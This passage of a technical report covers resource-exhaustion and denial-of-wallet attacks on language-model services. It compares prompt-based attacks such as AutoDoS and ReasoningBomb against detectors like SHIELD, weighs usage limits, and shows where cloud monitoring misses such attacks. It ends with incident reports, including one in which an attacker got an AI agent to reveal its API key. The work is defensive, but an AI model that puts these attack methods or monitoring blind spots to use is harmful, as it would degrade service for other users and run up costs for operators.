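| Attack | Perplexity filter | Language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| EOGen | 95.8% | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| RL-GOAL (gibberish) | 99.2% | 93.7% | 99.6% |

Sivaroopan and colleagues say that SHIELD consistently scored highest, but the perplexity filter did slightly better on EOGen. SHIELD's advantage is clearest on AutoDoS, where the database gives the language model examples of fluent attacks.

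A detector's false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from its F1 score alone. SHIELD could have scored 95.3% on EOGen by catching 91% of attacks with no false alarms, or by catching every attack with 9% of its alarms being false. In the second case, if the test had equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, SHIELD would have wrongly flagged about 10% of the ordinary prompts.

The researchers chose a cautious similarity threshold for the first check that produced no false alarms on 100 validation prompts. Even if all 100 had been ordinary, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. The ordinary prompts came from the same five question sets that Zhang and colleagues used. A consultant's request for a detailed report with dozens of linked parts would look much more like an AutoDoS prompt than any of those questions do.

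The checks also delay ordinary prompts, which have to pass all three. Sivaroopan and colleagues emphasize that the slow third check can be avoided, but this applies only to attacks caught early. The checks take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds, so they would add about 1.8 seconds to an ordinary prompt's wait for a first token if the model starts only after the last check. For comparison, LoopLLM raised the average wait on Qwen3-8B to 1.8 seconds in the shared-server tests. An operator could avoid most of the delay by starting the answer while the third check runs, then stopping it if the check finds an attack.

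SHIELD's learning also depends on a separate signal, an abnormally long answer. A legitimate request can also trigger this learning, and if the system stored it as an attack, similar legitimate requests would later fail the first check. Sivaroopan and colleagues recommend human supervision before the system automatically lowers the threshold. They tested several known attack types but not attackers who adapted to SHIELD, and they describe protecting the checking model as an open problem. The checking model can have a low output cap because it writes nothing for users. A prompt that makes the model reach the cap counts as suspicious, so the operator accepts some false alarms to keep the check from running too long.

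### Limits that need no detection

An operator can also limit how much each customer can use, without deciding who is an attacker. In the table, "customer" means a single account, or all the accounts that the operator can link to the same person or company.

| Limit | What it bounds | What gets through | Legitimate users who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limit | Requests per customer in a period | A few very long generations | Applications that send many short requests |
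| Token budget | Total tokens, and so the bill | A burst that spends the budget at once | Heavy users who run out |
| Output cap | Length of one generation | Many capped generations or repeated agent steps | People who need long answers or reasoning |
| Memory quota | KV cache that one customer holds | Combined use by many accounts | People with long documents or conversations |
| Fair queuing | One customer's share of service | Slower decode caused by requests already running | People whose long requests wait for their turn |
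| Skip-ahead admission | Head-of-line blocking | Slower decode, and small requests that fill the gaps | People whose long prompts others overtake |

The earlier figures for Qwen3-8B on one L40S GPU, whose cache holds about 180,000 tokens, show how the limits differ in practice.

**Request limits** are poorly suited to this kind of attack because they cap the number of requests, not the cache space each one uses. The cache holds only 17 answers of 10,000 tokens, so an attacker limited to ten requests a minute could send enough requests in two minutes to fill it as the answers grew.

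**Token budgets** limit the financial loss. A daily budget of 200,000 output tokens allows 400 ordinary answers and, at $1.50 per million tokens, costs at most 30 cents. But it also allows 20 simultaneous answers of 10,000 tokens each, which is again enough to fill the cache. A shorter budget period would prevent such bursts. The operator must also decide how to count requests that are still running, because their final length is unknown. If the operator reserves the maximum length for each one, the customer stays within budget, but the operator can end up rejecting requests that would have been short.

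For agents, usage limits have to cover the whole task. Zhou and colleagues found that per-session token caps and limits on tool calls both bounded the cost, but the attack still succeeded in most cases by using whatever the limit allowed. On Llama-3.3-70B, a session cap of 16,384 tokens would reduce the maximum output-token amplification from 315-fold to 63-fold, but many legitimate tasks with several tools would need more tokens than the cap allows.

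**Output caps** reduce the memory each request can take. With 500-token prompts and a cap of 4,096 output tokens, an attacker would need about 39 full-length requests to fill the cache instead of 17. Wang and colleagues' only direct evidence is the Llama-3.1 test described earlier, in which a total limit of 8,192 tokens probably helped keep other users' waits short.

**Memory quotas** address cache exhaustion most directly. If each customer could hold only 10% of the cache, or 18,000 tokens, one attacker could not fill it. An ordinary customer could still run 18 requests of 1,000 tokens at once. But nobody could run a request of the model's maximum length, 40,960 tokens, and ten accounts could still fill the cache. A fixed quota also leaves memory idle when few customers are active. Wang and colleagues conclude that quotas work only if the operator applies them to the person or company behind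 the accounts.

**Fair queuing** also depends on identity. If ten ordinary customers and one attacker always have requests waiting, the attacker gets an eleventh of the service with one account and half with ten. Wang and colleagues warn that strict fairness can also starve legitimate users with long contexts.

**Skip-ahead admission** lets smaller requests overtake a large one at the front of the queue, which removes the delay it would cause them. An operator could protect large requests by limiting how often others may overtake them, but this would bring back some of the delay.

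Wang and colleagues suggest two further changes to the server. When memory runs out, it could evict the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. This would evict attackers' requests more often, but also those of people with long documents, and rebuilding the larger caches would take more computation. The server could also hold back output briefly and send it in larger pieces. This would hide the timing signal that the researchers' attack relies on and make the attack less efficient, but text would arrive less smoothly for every user.

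The evidence for most of these limits is reasoning about how servers work. Wang and colleagues measured the effects of adding GPUs and of the Llama-3.1 length limit, but not of quotas, fair queuing or skip-ahead admission. Miao and colleagues tested their attack in an emulated service against an output cap, per-user rate limits, blocking of network addresses, loop detection and monitoring for excessive reasoning. None restored the service's performance to its level without an attack.

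### When customers want long answers

Wang and colleagues argue against relying on strict length limits because customers increasingly use models to search large document collections and analyse whole code repositories. The measurements described earlier support this argument for some tasks. MiniMax-M2 averaged 17,760 output tokens on competition mathematics, so a cap of 16,384 tokens would cut off many legitimate answers. Raising Qwen3-8B's reasoning limit greatly improved its accuracy in mathematics but helped little on science questions.

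A low default cap that customers can raise would therefore do less harm than one fixed limit for everybody. Combined with a token budget per customer, it would let a mathematician use the allowance for a few long proofs and a shop use it for thousands of short replies, without the operator having to judge which was worthwhile.

Wang and colleagues also propose tracking each user's ratio of output to input tokens, and slowing or isolating users who regularly trigger very long answers. The ratio alone would be misleading, because in the tests of ReasoningBomb it was 96.6 for ordinary competition problems but only 2.2 for AutoDoS, an attack that uses long prompts. Total output per account would be a better measure. If a customer turns out to be honest, slowing their account is easier to reverse than suspending it.

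In a later survey, Zhang and colleagues describe systems that shorten reasoning without a fixed cap, either by giving harder questions larger token budgets or by stopping once confidence in the answer is high enough. They note that most of this work aims to save resources on ordinary requests and does not test resistance to attackers. A system that sets budgets by apparent difficulty could give an attack more tokens, because puzzles like ReasoningBomb's are designed to seem hard.

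## What each layer of a cloud deployment can see

Each operator in a layered deployment collects a different part of the data that detectors and usage limits depend on. An application developer can tell which tool or document a task involved, but not whether the server is short of memory. The model provider can see the shortage but may not know whose requests caused it.

| Operator | Can see | Delay and detail | Cannot see | Can do |
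|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application developer using a managed interface | Own prompts, tool calls, tokens, response times and charges | Own records: as each call ends. Provider's metrics: often a minute or more later, by model, project or key | KV cache, queue, GPU load, other customers | Cancel the task, remove the tool, cap output, set a spending limit |
| Gateway | Each developer's calls and tokens, sometimes prompts | As each call ends, by developer or application | State of the servers, work between calls | Set a budget or rate limit for each developer |
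| Model provider, or a developer who runs a model on rented GPUs | KV cache, queue, preemptions, tokens | Five seconds to several minutes, by model and machine | Purpose of the task, customers behind a gateway | Cap, delay or stop requests, change the scheduler, add machines |
| Cloud host | GPU utilization, reserved memory, temperature, power | Seconds to minutes, by machine or GPU | Prompts, tokens, the renter's customers | Add or withdraw machines, contact the renter |

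How much a developer can see depends largely on how they access the model. With a managed interface, the developer sends requests to a provider's shared servers and usually pays by the token. With rented GPUs, the developer runs the model and the serving engine, and can read the engine's records.

### Managed interfaces

Amazon Bedrock is a managed service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offers models from several companies. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*, Bedrock's main interface reports tokens, response times, time to first token (TTFT) and rejected requests, but breaks them down only by model. Ten applications that use the same model under one account therefore appear as a single total. For Bedrock's other interface, which works with software written for OpenAI, AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle inference using CloudWatch metrics* lists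 token counts for each project and each request, but no latency figures yet.

Developers can use Bedrock's figures to tell longer answers from a slower service. AWS recommends calculating the output speed:

output speed = output tokens / (total response time − TTFT)

For example, the normal speed in one of the shared-server tests described earlier was 35 milliseconds per token, or about 29 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 17.5 seconds after the first token. If the time rises to 97 seconds and the speed falls to 5 tokens per second, the service has slowed down, perhaps because of other customers' requests. If the time rises to 350 seconds but the speed stays at 29 tokens per second, the developer's answers have grown to 10,000 tokens.

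Microsoft publishes metrics for Azure OpenAI, its managed service for OpenAI's models, at one-minute intervals. They cover tokens and several kinds of latency by region, model and deployment, so a developer can tell applications apart by giving each its own deployment. Customers who reserve capacity also see how much of it they are using, and Azure rejects further calls once they reach 100%. Microsoft's reference is inconsistent about whether pay-as-you-go customers can see output speed.

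For managed models on Vertex AI, Google Cloud publishes the full distribution of time to first token (TTFT), grouped by prompt and answer length. This lets a developer check whether short requests are also waiting longer. If they are, the likely cause is a busy server rather than the developer's own long prompts.

OpenAI's *Usage* reference describes token totals broken down by project, user, API key and model. The "user" is a member of the developer's organization, not a visitor to its application. OpenAI supplies the totals by the minute, hour or day (the default). Charges are available only by the day, according to AprovanLabs' *GET /organization/costs*, a third-party copy of the API specification.

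None of these metrics shows how full the provider's KV cache is or how many requests are waiting. Developers can collect other missing information by recording their own calls. The *Gen AI* list from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes monitoring data, defines common names for these records, including tokens, tool names, tool results, retrieved documents and conversation identifiers. With these records, a developer could trace a long answer to the document or tool that caused it, which they couldn't do from the provider's token totals alone.

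### Rented GPUs

AWS's SageMaker service lets customers run a model of their choice on rented machines. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI detailed observability for inference endpoints*, customers can see KV-cache use, queue length and batch size from vLLM or SGLang. They can choose a reporting interval of 10 seconds to 5 minutes, and the default is one minute.

SageMaker also passes on readings from DCGM, NVIDIA's software for monitoring data-centre GPUs. AWS names fields for GPU utilization, memory-copy utilization and temperature, but its summary of the GPU metrics doesn't list power or energy, which DCGM can also record. Customers of ECS, AWS's service for running packaged applications, have had similar GPU data since April 2026. AWS's *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026) mentions utilization, memory, hardware health and temperature for each device.

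Data can take longer to arrive on Vertex AI. For models that customers deploy themselves, Google Cloud samples machine memory and network traffic every minute, but a sample can take another six minutes to appear, so the newest reading on a dashboard may be about seven minutes old.

The serving engine has the most direct evidence of memory exhaustion. vLLM's *Metrics* documentation describes counts of running and waiting requests and the share of KV-cache blocks in use, all of which the engine can log every five seconds. The engine also counts requests that ended because they reached a length limit, and a sudden rise in that count is an easily measured sign of runaway output. Other metrics sample how long blocks stay in the cache, which helps an operator find requests that hold memory through a long decode. vLLM's *Production Metrics* adds a running total of preemptions.

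By default, vLLM labels its metrics with the model's name but not the customer's. An operator who sees a full cache still has to match the engine's requests with account records to find out which customers are using it.

Operators also need to switch on detailed monitoring before an attack. In AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI enhanced metrics for inference endpoints*, the breakdown by machine, container and GPU is off by default, and enabling it on a running service requires a new deployment. AWS keeps data recorded more often than once a minute for only three hours, so later investigations have to rely on coarser records.

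### How information gets lost

#### Requests that have not finished

Some metrics omit a request until it finishes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports observability of First Token Latency and Quota Consumption* (2026) describes metrics that update every minute, but only for requests that have completed successfully. At 45 milliseconds per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes seven and a half minutes. Its time to first token could take more than eight minutes to appear in the metrics, even if the first token arrived almost at once. A request that fails may never appear in them.

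vLLM's count of running requests includes a long generation from the start, but its record of output lengths does not include that generation until it ends. Users stuck in the queue are missing from the TTFT figures for a similar reason, since the engine cannot record a first token that it has not produced.

#### Tokens in place of memory and energy

Azure's "processed inference tokens" metric adds prompt and output tokens together, so a 10,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer has the same total as a 500-token prompt with a 10,000-token answer. By the token-steps formula from the theory section, the first request occupies about 5 million token-steps of KV cache and the second about 55 million. The second also takes far more decode steps, and therefore more energy. If every customer switched from the first kind of request to the second, a graph of the combined total would not change.

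Token use can also be a misleading guide to how much quota is left. Bedrock decides whether to reject a request by reserving its prompt tokens plus the maximum output that the developer allows. Suppose 100 requests start together, each with a 500-token prompt and a maximum of 4,096 output tokens. They reserve 459,600 tokens, even if they generate only 200 tokens each and use 70,000 in total. AWS warns that its estimate of quota use does not reflect these reservations. It also counts rejected requests separately, so a dashboard that shows only completed requests and errors could look normal while Bedrock is turning customers away.

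#### Averages and infrequent samples

Azure reports latency as a minimum, maximum or average. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive in a minute and each normally waits 0.2 seconds for a first token. The table shows what happens if one of them, or 20 of them, waits 30 seconds instead:

| Requests that wait 30 seconds | Average | Maximum | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 s | 30 s | 0.2 s |
| 20 | 0.80 s | 30 s | 30 s |

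The average stays below a second in both cases and the maximum is the same, so only the 99th percentile clearly separates an isolated delay from a problem that affects many users. AWS re:Post's *How to Create a CloudWatch Dashboard to Monitor Amazon Bedrock Inference Workloads* recommends that percentile for response times. For output tokens, it uses the average to show the length of a typical answer and the maximum to show the longest.

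Infrequent sampling can also miss short peaks. If the KV cache is full for 10 seconds and SageMaker reads its occupancy once a minute, the chance of catching the peak is one in six. A running total of preemptions is more reliable because any increase is still visible at the next reading.

Even detailed measurements lose information when software sorts them into ranges. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*, which are still in development, recommend duration ranges that end at 81.92 seconds. All longer durations go into one open-ended range, which doesn't distinguish a 90-second answer from a ten-minute one. Developers who expect long reasoning would need to add more ranges.

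#### Many customers behind one key

A gateway may send every developer's requests to the provider with the same API key. In the earlier detection example, one attacking account used 5 million of a service's 55 million tokens. A gateway could identify that account, but the provider would see only a 10% rise in the key's total usage, which might be ordinary variation.

The gateway can preserve the distinction if its operator configures it to. A personal blog post, Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service*, shows token counts from a Microsoft gateway split by application, model and network address. These counts appear in the gateway owner's monitoring account, and the provider does not automatically receive them.

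#### Automatic scaling

A service that adds machines under load may stay fast while its costs rise. Suppose a developer normally rents two GPUs at $3 an hour each and allows the service to expand to ten. A sustained attack could add eight GPUs, costing $576 a day, without triggering an alarm on response times. The number of machines would be a better warning. Google Cloud shows the current and target number of model replicas, usually within three minutes.

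On a managed interface, the provider pays for extra machines and the developer pays for extra tokens. OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher usage tiers as their spending grows, and these tiers usually have higher rate limits. An attack that went unnoticed for long enough could therefore raise the victim's limits and allow even more traffic.

#### Reasoning and internal calls

OpenAI's usage totals divide output into text, audio and images, with no separate field for reasoning. If output rises from 500 to 10,000 tokens per request, an operator can't tell from the totals whether visible answers or hidden reasoning grew. Developers can record reasoning tokens in a separate OpenTelemetry field if the provider returns the count with each response.

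Agents and safety filters also make calls that users never see. Answering one question may take six model calls, so counting user requests would understate the work. For agents that run on Bedrock, AWS reports the number of model calls and tokens. These counts could help operators distinguish a loop, which would raise the number of calls per task, from longer answers, which would raise the number of tokens per call.

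#### Power without prompts

The cloud host can measure electricity use but usually has no access to the renter's prompts or accounts. Renters may also have an incomplete view of the hardware. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) argue that virtualization, which divides hardware among renters, hides the low-level data needed to attribute hardware use. They also warn that someone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters.

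One proposed method gives the GPU test computations and uses the response time to infer how busy it is. This could help when nobody trusts the host's counters. But the tests take GPU time and energy, and they cannot identify which customer's requests are keeping the GPU busy.

### One tool loop, layer by layer

The following example combines these gaps in one incident. Its figures are invented, except for the server's memory, which comes from the vLLM deployment guide described earlier. The times are inferred from documentation and show when data could reach an operator. How long people take to notice also depends on alarms and on whether anyone is on duty.

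Eight developers run agents that use the same faulty tool server. All eight send their requests through one gateway to a Llama-3.3-70B model on a GPU with room for 550,000 cached tokens. Ordinary traffic already fills 30% of the cache. In each developer's application, one task starts a loop of six model calls. Each call produces 12,000 tokens at 40 tokens per second, so it lasts five minutes, and each new call includes all the output from earlier calls in the loop.

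| Time | Event | KV cache in use | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Eight tasks start | 30% | Provider, as eight more running requests |
| 5 min | First calls end | 47% | Developers and gateway, from the token counts |
| 6 min | One-minute usage totals become available | 51% | Gateway, from the provider's usage page |
| 10 min | Second calls end | 65% | Developers, as a repeated tool call |
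| 20 min | Cache fills | 100% | Provider, from preemptions and the queue. Other users, from delays |
| Next day | Daily charges appear | Back to normal | Gateway's finance staff |

The end user might be the first to suspect a problem, when a task that normally takes ten seconds is still running after a minute. Cancelling the task would help only if the application also cancelled the model call.

Each developer's own records show a 12,000-token answer after five minutes and the same tool call again after ten. This is enough information for the developer to stop the task, and an alarm on tokens per task could stop it automatically. But each developer sees only one unusual task and may mistake it for a minor bug. If the agents ran on AWS's AgentCore service, some data could arrive too late to help. AWS warns that its records of resource use may be delayed by up to an hour, and without the slowdown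 from a full cache, the whole loop would be over in 30 minutes.

The gateway can more easily connect the cases. It could find eight customers with unusually long calls and, if it keeps prompts, see that they all use the same tool. The interval over which usage is totalled matters here too. If the gateway normally uses 50 million tokens a day, it averages about 35,000 a minute. When the first calls end, they add 96,000 tokens to a single minute, nearly three times the usual total. Over a full day, which is OpenAI's default interval, the loops add 576,000 output tokens, just over 1%, so the incident would be almost invisible.

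The model provider can see the cache filling from the start, but the cause is unclear until the first calls end. Even then, all eight requests use the gateway's key, so suspending it would stop the loops but also cut off the gateway's other customers. Stopping individual long requests would do less harm but could end legitimate work. The provider handles the prompts that name the tool, but it may have promised not to inspect or keep them.

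The cloud host has little reason to notice the attack, because the serving engine reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts and the GPU was already busy with ordinary traffic. If the provider's software responds to the queue by renting another machine, the host records a new rental. New users could then use the second machine while the loops continue on the first.

At $1.50 per million tokens, the output from all eight tasks would cost 86 cents. Rereading the earlier output would add to that, but the total would still be far too small to trigger a normal spending alert. The spending data would therefore give little warning of the delay to other users.

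### The case for limited visibility

A provider can recognize patterns that no single customer can, because it can compare prompts and lengths across all the accounts over which an attacker spreads requests. Azure already gives its customers one result of this kind of analysis, a count of potentially abusive users, as part of safety metrics that concern harmful content, not resource use. A provider could report suspicious consumption in the same way, warning customers without showing them one another's data.

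Keeping information within one layer also protects privacy. Prompts can contain medical questions, contracts or private code. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded inputs and outputs are likely to contain sensitive or personal information, and that tool results may too. For Bedrock, AWS's *Model Invocations* page tells customers to enable logging if they want to see prompts and answers, and recommends masking sensitive data. A gateway can hold the same material. Logs from Microsoft's gateway service record prompts as well as token use, according to Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*.

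Even measurements that contain no text can reveal something about other customers. If a provider published the KV-cache occupancy of a shared server, each customer could estimate how busy the others were. An attacker could also learn when the cache was nearly full. In the Fill and Squeeze attack described earlier, the attacker has to infer this from response times, so a live figure would make the attack easier.

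On a SageMaker endpoint, by contrast, the engine's metrics describe the customer's own workload. This may be one reason customers get cache data for rented machines but not for managed interfaces, though none of the companies says so.

Noor and colleagues also warn that sharing KV caches between customers can expose prompts. Some engines save work by reusing the cache from an earlier prompt that began with the same text. If an engine did this across customers, one customer could learn from a report of cached tokens that somebody else had recently sent the same text. Keeping each customer's cache separate would prevent this, but the server would have to repeat some prefill.

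A provider could reduce the leakage by reporting shared load as "normal" or "high", with a delay of several minutes. Customers could still use these reports to investigate an incident afterwards, but they would be less useful for stopping a loop that fills the cache in 20 minutes.

### Customer identifiers

A gateway could label each customer's requests with a random identifier unique to that customer, without revealing the customer's name to the provider. The provider could then total the tokens and cache use for each identifier, and slow one customer without suspending the gateway's key. In the tool-loop example, an identifier for each task would be even more useful, because it would link the six calls.

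The provider would still learn how many customers the gateway has and could build a history of each one's requests. Changing the identifiers daily would limit that history but make slow attacks harder to track. The method also depends on an honest gateway and, like memory quotas, on accounts that correspond to real customers.

### Spending alerts and hard limits

OpenAI's *Spend limits* guide describes two controls. An alert sends a notification but lets requests continue, while a hard limit makes the API reject requests for the rest of the month. Hard limits are newer. In an older thread on OpenAI's community forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a participant complained that a project's monthly budget sent alerts but did not stop spending.

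A hard spending limit caps the bill, but it can also turn a denial-of-wallet attack into an outage. An attacker who uses up a monthly budget on the first day shuts down the application until someone raises the limit or the month ends. Separate limits can contain the damage. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists different error codes for the spending limits of an organization, a project and an API key. If each application has its own project, one can reach its spending limit while the others keep working.

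Spending limits do little to protect co-tenants. At $1.50 per million tokens, a monthly limit of $1,000 allows about 667 million output tokens, more than a thousand times what the eight tasks generated. A limit on tokens per task, or on the KV cache that one customer can hold, would take effect much earlier.

### Resource use for each request

OpenTelemetry's list has no fields for memory, energy or cost. A provider could return these figures with each answer, but some would depend on the other requests in the batch. For example, there are several ways to divide a batch's energy among its requests, and one request's share can change with the number and length of the others. An exact energy figure could therefore reveal how busy the server was. A queueing time or preemption count would reveal this more directly.

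Token-steps avoid the problem because they depend only on the customer's own prompt and output lengths, so the provider would not have to disclose anything about its other customers. A developer can already calculate them from each call's token counts. In the tool loop, each task produced 144 times as much output as an ordinary 500-token answer, but its KV-cache use, in token-steps, was about 6,900 times that of an ordinary request with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer. An alarm based on token-steps would therefore make the loop stand out much more clearly.

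### Agreed escalation

Operators in different layers could also agree in advance what to report and who acts first. In the example, the provider would send the gateway the times, identifiers and token counts of the unusual requests, without needing to share any prompts. The gateway would look for a common cause and tell the affected developers to disconnect the tool.

The agreement would need deadlines and an automatic channel, since an email read the next morning would be too late. It would also need a rule for when the gateway does not respond. For example, the provider could slow requests with the reported identifiers once the cache was 80% full, which in this case would leave about five minutes before it filled. The provider would suspend the shared key only if slowing those requests failed.

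## Incident reports and vulnerability records

The best-documented real attacks on language-model services are network floods and thefts of access credentials. Neither needs a prompt designed to waste computation, but both can produce the slow service or large bill that a resource-exhaustion attack would cause. A surge of legitimate users can look much the same from outside. An operator with good records could usually tell these causes apart:

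| Cause | Network traffic | Requests reaching the engine | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flood | Far above normal | Normal or fewer | Normal |
| Surge of users | Above normal | Far above normal, from many accounts | Normal |
| Stolen credentials | Little change | Above normal on one account | Often normal |
| Resource-exhaustion attack | Little change | Often little change | Far above normal |

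### DeepSeek's disruption in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, and its assistant soon passed ChatGPT in Apple's download rankings. At 21:33 on 27 January, China time, DeepSeek (2025) opened an incident notice for its web chat and API. Shortly after midnight it announced that it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", and it repeated the message that afternoon. In later updates it reported identifying an issue and making fixes, but gave no cause. It closed the notice on 8 February.

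DeepSeek blamed attacks for the limit on registrations but did not say how much of the disruption they caused. It attributed none of the disruption to demand and gave no figures for traffic or requests. The company did not answer questions about the source of the attacks, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*, or specify their nature, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*.

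The most detailed outside evidence comes from NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). NSFOCUS sells protection against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. It detected three such attacks on the network address of DeepSeek's API between 25 and 27 January, and two on the chat system's address on 20 and 25 January. After DeepSeek changed addresses on 28 January, the attackers followed with new floods the same day.

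These were mostly reflection attacks. The attacker sends small queries to misconfigured servers around the world and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers' much larger replies go to the victim. The replies clog the victim's network connection without reaching the model, so they generate no tokens and take up no KV cache.

The timing suggests these floods were only part of the problem. The last one NSFOCUS recorded before DeepSeek opened its notice began at 18:09 on 27 January. The three API floods lasted 35 minutes on average, or about 105 minutes in total. Even if the last one had lasted all 105 minutes, it would have ended by 19:55, more than an hour and a half before the notice. DeepSeek may have been slow to post the notice, or NSFOCUS may have missed other attacks.

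The Chinese security laboratory XLab did find other attacks. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* reports that XLab identified two botnets (networks of hijacked machines) whose operators attack targets for hire. XLab also reported password guessing. But half of the addresses it traced were exits of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* says this may reflect DeepSeek's restrictions on overseas mobile users. Some of the suspicious traffic could therefore have come from people who only wanted to use the service.

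An outside expert in SC Media UK's *DeepSeek Faces Down Attack Upon Launch* suggested that DeepSeek may have failed to cope with legitimate demand. The limit on registrations fits that explanation fairly well, since it would reduce the load from new users or fake accounts but would do nothing against a reflection flood, which needs no account. Network attacks almost certainly took place, since two laboratories detected them, but how much of the disruption they caused is unknown. None of this evidence points to resource-intensive prompts.

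OpenAI gave a similarly brief explanation in November 2023, when it attributed ChatGPT outages to an abnormal traffic pattern that resembled a DDoS attack.

### Stolen access to models

In LLMjacking, a thief uses stolen credentials to run language models at the owner's expense. The cloud-security company Sysdig named the attack in May 2024, after it found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to target ten model services. The attackers planned to sell the access to other criminals.

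LLMjacking is usually not resource exhaustion as defined earlier. The thief or the thief's customers want the answers, so each request may use no more computation than its task needs. But the harm to the victim is the same as in a denial-of-wallet attack, and the same spending controls apply.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports findings from LLMjacking cases that Google's security teams investigated across several cloud and model providers. In some cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies on three continents. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the highest losses at about $1 million.

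At an assumed price of $15 per million output tokens, $100,000 would buy about 6.7 billion tokens, or 77,000 a second over a day. That rate is more than 20 times the normal output of the eight-GPU server in the tool-attack experiment described earlier. A large provider might absorb the load without delaying other customers. If it did not, those customers could not tell that a stolen key was slowing their answers.

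#### A theft hidden by heavy use

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an unusually detailed report of a theft from its own account. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine. A bug disabled the login and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, got an agent to reveal its API key, and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but METR received no bill because the model's developer had given it free credits.

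METR gives several reasons for its failure to notice sooner:

- Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to seeing unexplained errors about rate limits.
- Its internal dashboard did not show everyone which requests the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits.
- The free credits had no natural ceiling, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

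METR staff eventually recognized that the increase did not come from any evaluation. The provider could not have checked this, because only METR knew which experiments it was running. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and monitoring for unusual use of keys.

#### Small customers with sudden bills

Small customers can spot a theft more easily, but often only after the charges have built up. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a small software business that normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models and ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the business was a team of three developers in Mexico and that Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Both articles rely on a Reddit post by a developer, who attributed the charges to a stolen key.

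The charges averaged about $1,715 an hour. At that rate, a hard limit equal to the usual monthly bill would have stopped them after about six minutes, if the provider had enforced it immediately. A daily spending report could have arrived only after $41,000 in charges.

In another case, the victim had not expected the key to work with a language model. The owner of a family tire shop's website in Brazil described the case in a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. The owner created the key in 2021 for Google Maps and used it on the public site. In late 2025, the owner approved the Gemini API for a separate internal app, which also gave the old key access to Gemini. The usual bill was about $44 a month, but on 10 June 2026 Google charged the owner's card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending.

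| Victim | Usual spending | Reported loss | Period | How the victim noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Heavy use on free credits | About $600,000 in credits | Three weeks | Usage that matched no evaluation |
| Developers in Mexico | $180 a month | $82,314 | 48 hours | The bill |
| Tire shop in Brazil | $44 a month | $7,500, plus $6,500 pending | Charged within an hour | Card charges |

#### Rented machines and the search for keys

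Thieves also rent GPUs in the victim's name. In a later case, Sysdig found that an attacker had taken credentials from publicly accessible cloud storage and used them to run models on Amazon Bedrock and start GPU machines for training. In April 2026, Google reported that another attacker had used an exposed access token to start high-performance GPU machines at the victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE. An alarm on model token use would miss these machines because they are billed as rentals.

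Attackers now use AI agents to look for credentials to cloud language-model services. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that spent two weeks looking for Bedrock credentials at Perplexity, an AI search company. It failed there but stole secrets from two other companies. In May 2026, attackers who used agents heavily also ran a campaign against METR, and they may have wanted access to advanced models.

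### An accidental bill with similar traces

A programming mistake can run up charges just as quickly. In 2020, the start-up Milkie Way tested a web-scraping program on Google Cloud with a budget of $7, which did not cap spending. The program kept calling itself, the service automatically added machines to handle the calls, and the company owed about $72,000 by the next day. Google later waived the bill.

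No language model was involved, but an AI agent stuck in a loop would leave similar evidence: a valid key, a sudden rise in calls and perhaps extra machines. The developer could not tell the loop from a theft by the bill alone, and would need to check whether the calls came from the company's own software and whether one task had kept repeating the same step.

### Vulnerability records for serving software

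A CVE record is an entry in a public catalogue of known software flaws. Two records from 2026 concern unlimited resource use in software that serves language models: *CVE-2026-24271*, published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540*. Both flaws are in interfaces that accept requests in OpenAI's format, which many applications use.

| | CVE-2026-24271 | CVE-2026-9540 |
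|---|---|---|
| Software | NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | vLLM, including the copies in three Red Hat products |
| Flaw | An attacker can make the software allocate GPU resources without limit | A remote attacker can make the software consume excessive resources |
| Possible effect | Denial of service | Temporary outage |
| Severity out of 10 | 6.2 (medium) | 5.3 (moderate) |
| Fixed version listed | None | None |
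| Other remedy listed | None | Allow network access only to trusted clients |

Red Hat's remedy, restricting the interface to a few trusted networks, suits a company that runs vLLM for its own staff. A public service cannot do this, although it can put a gateway in front of the engine.

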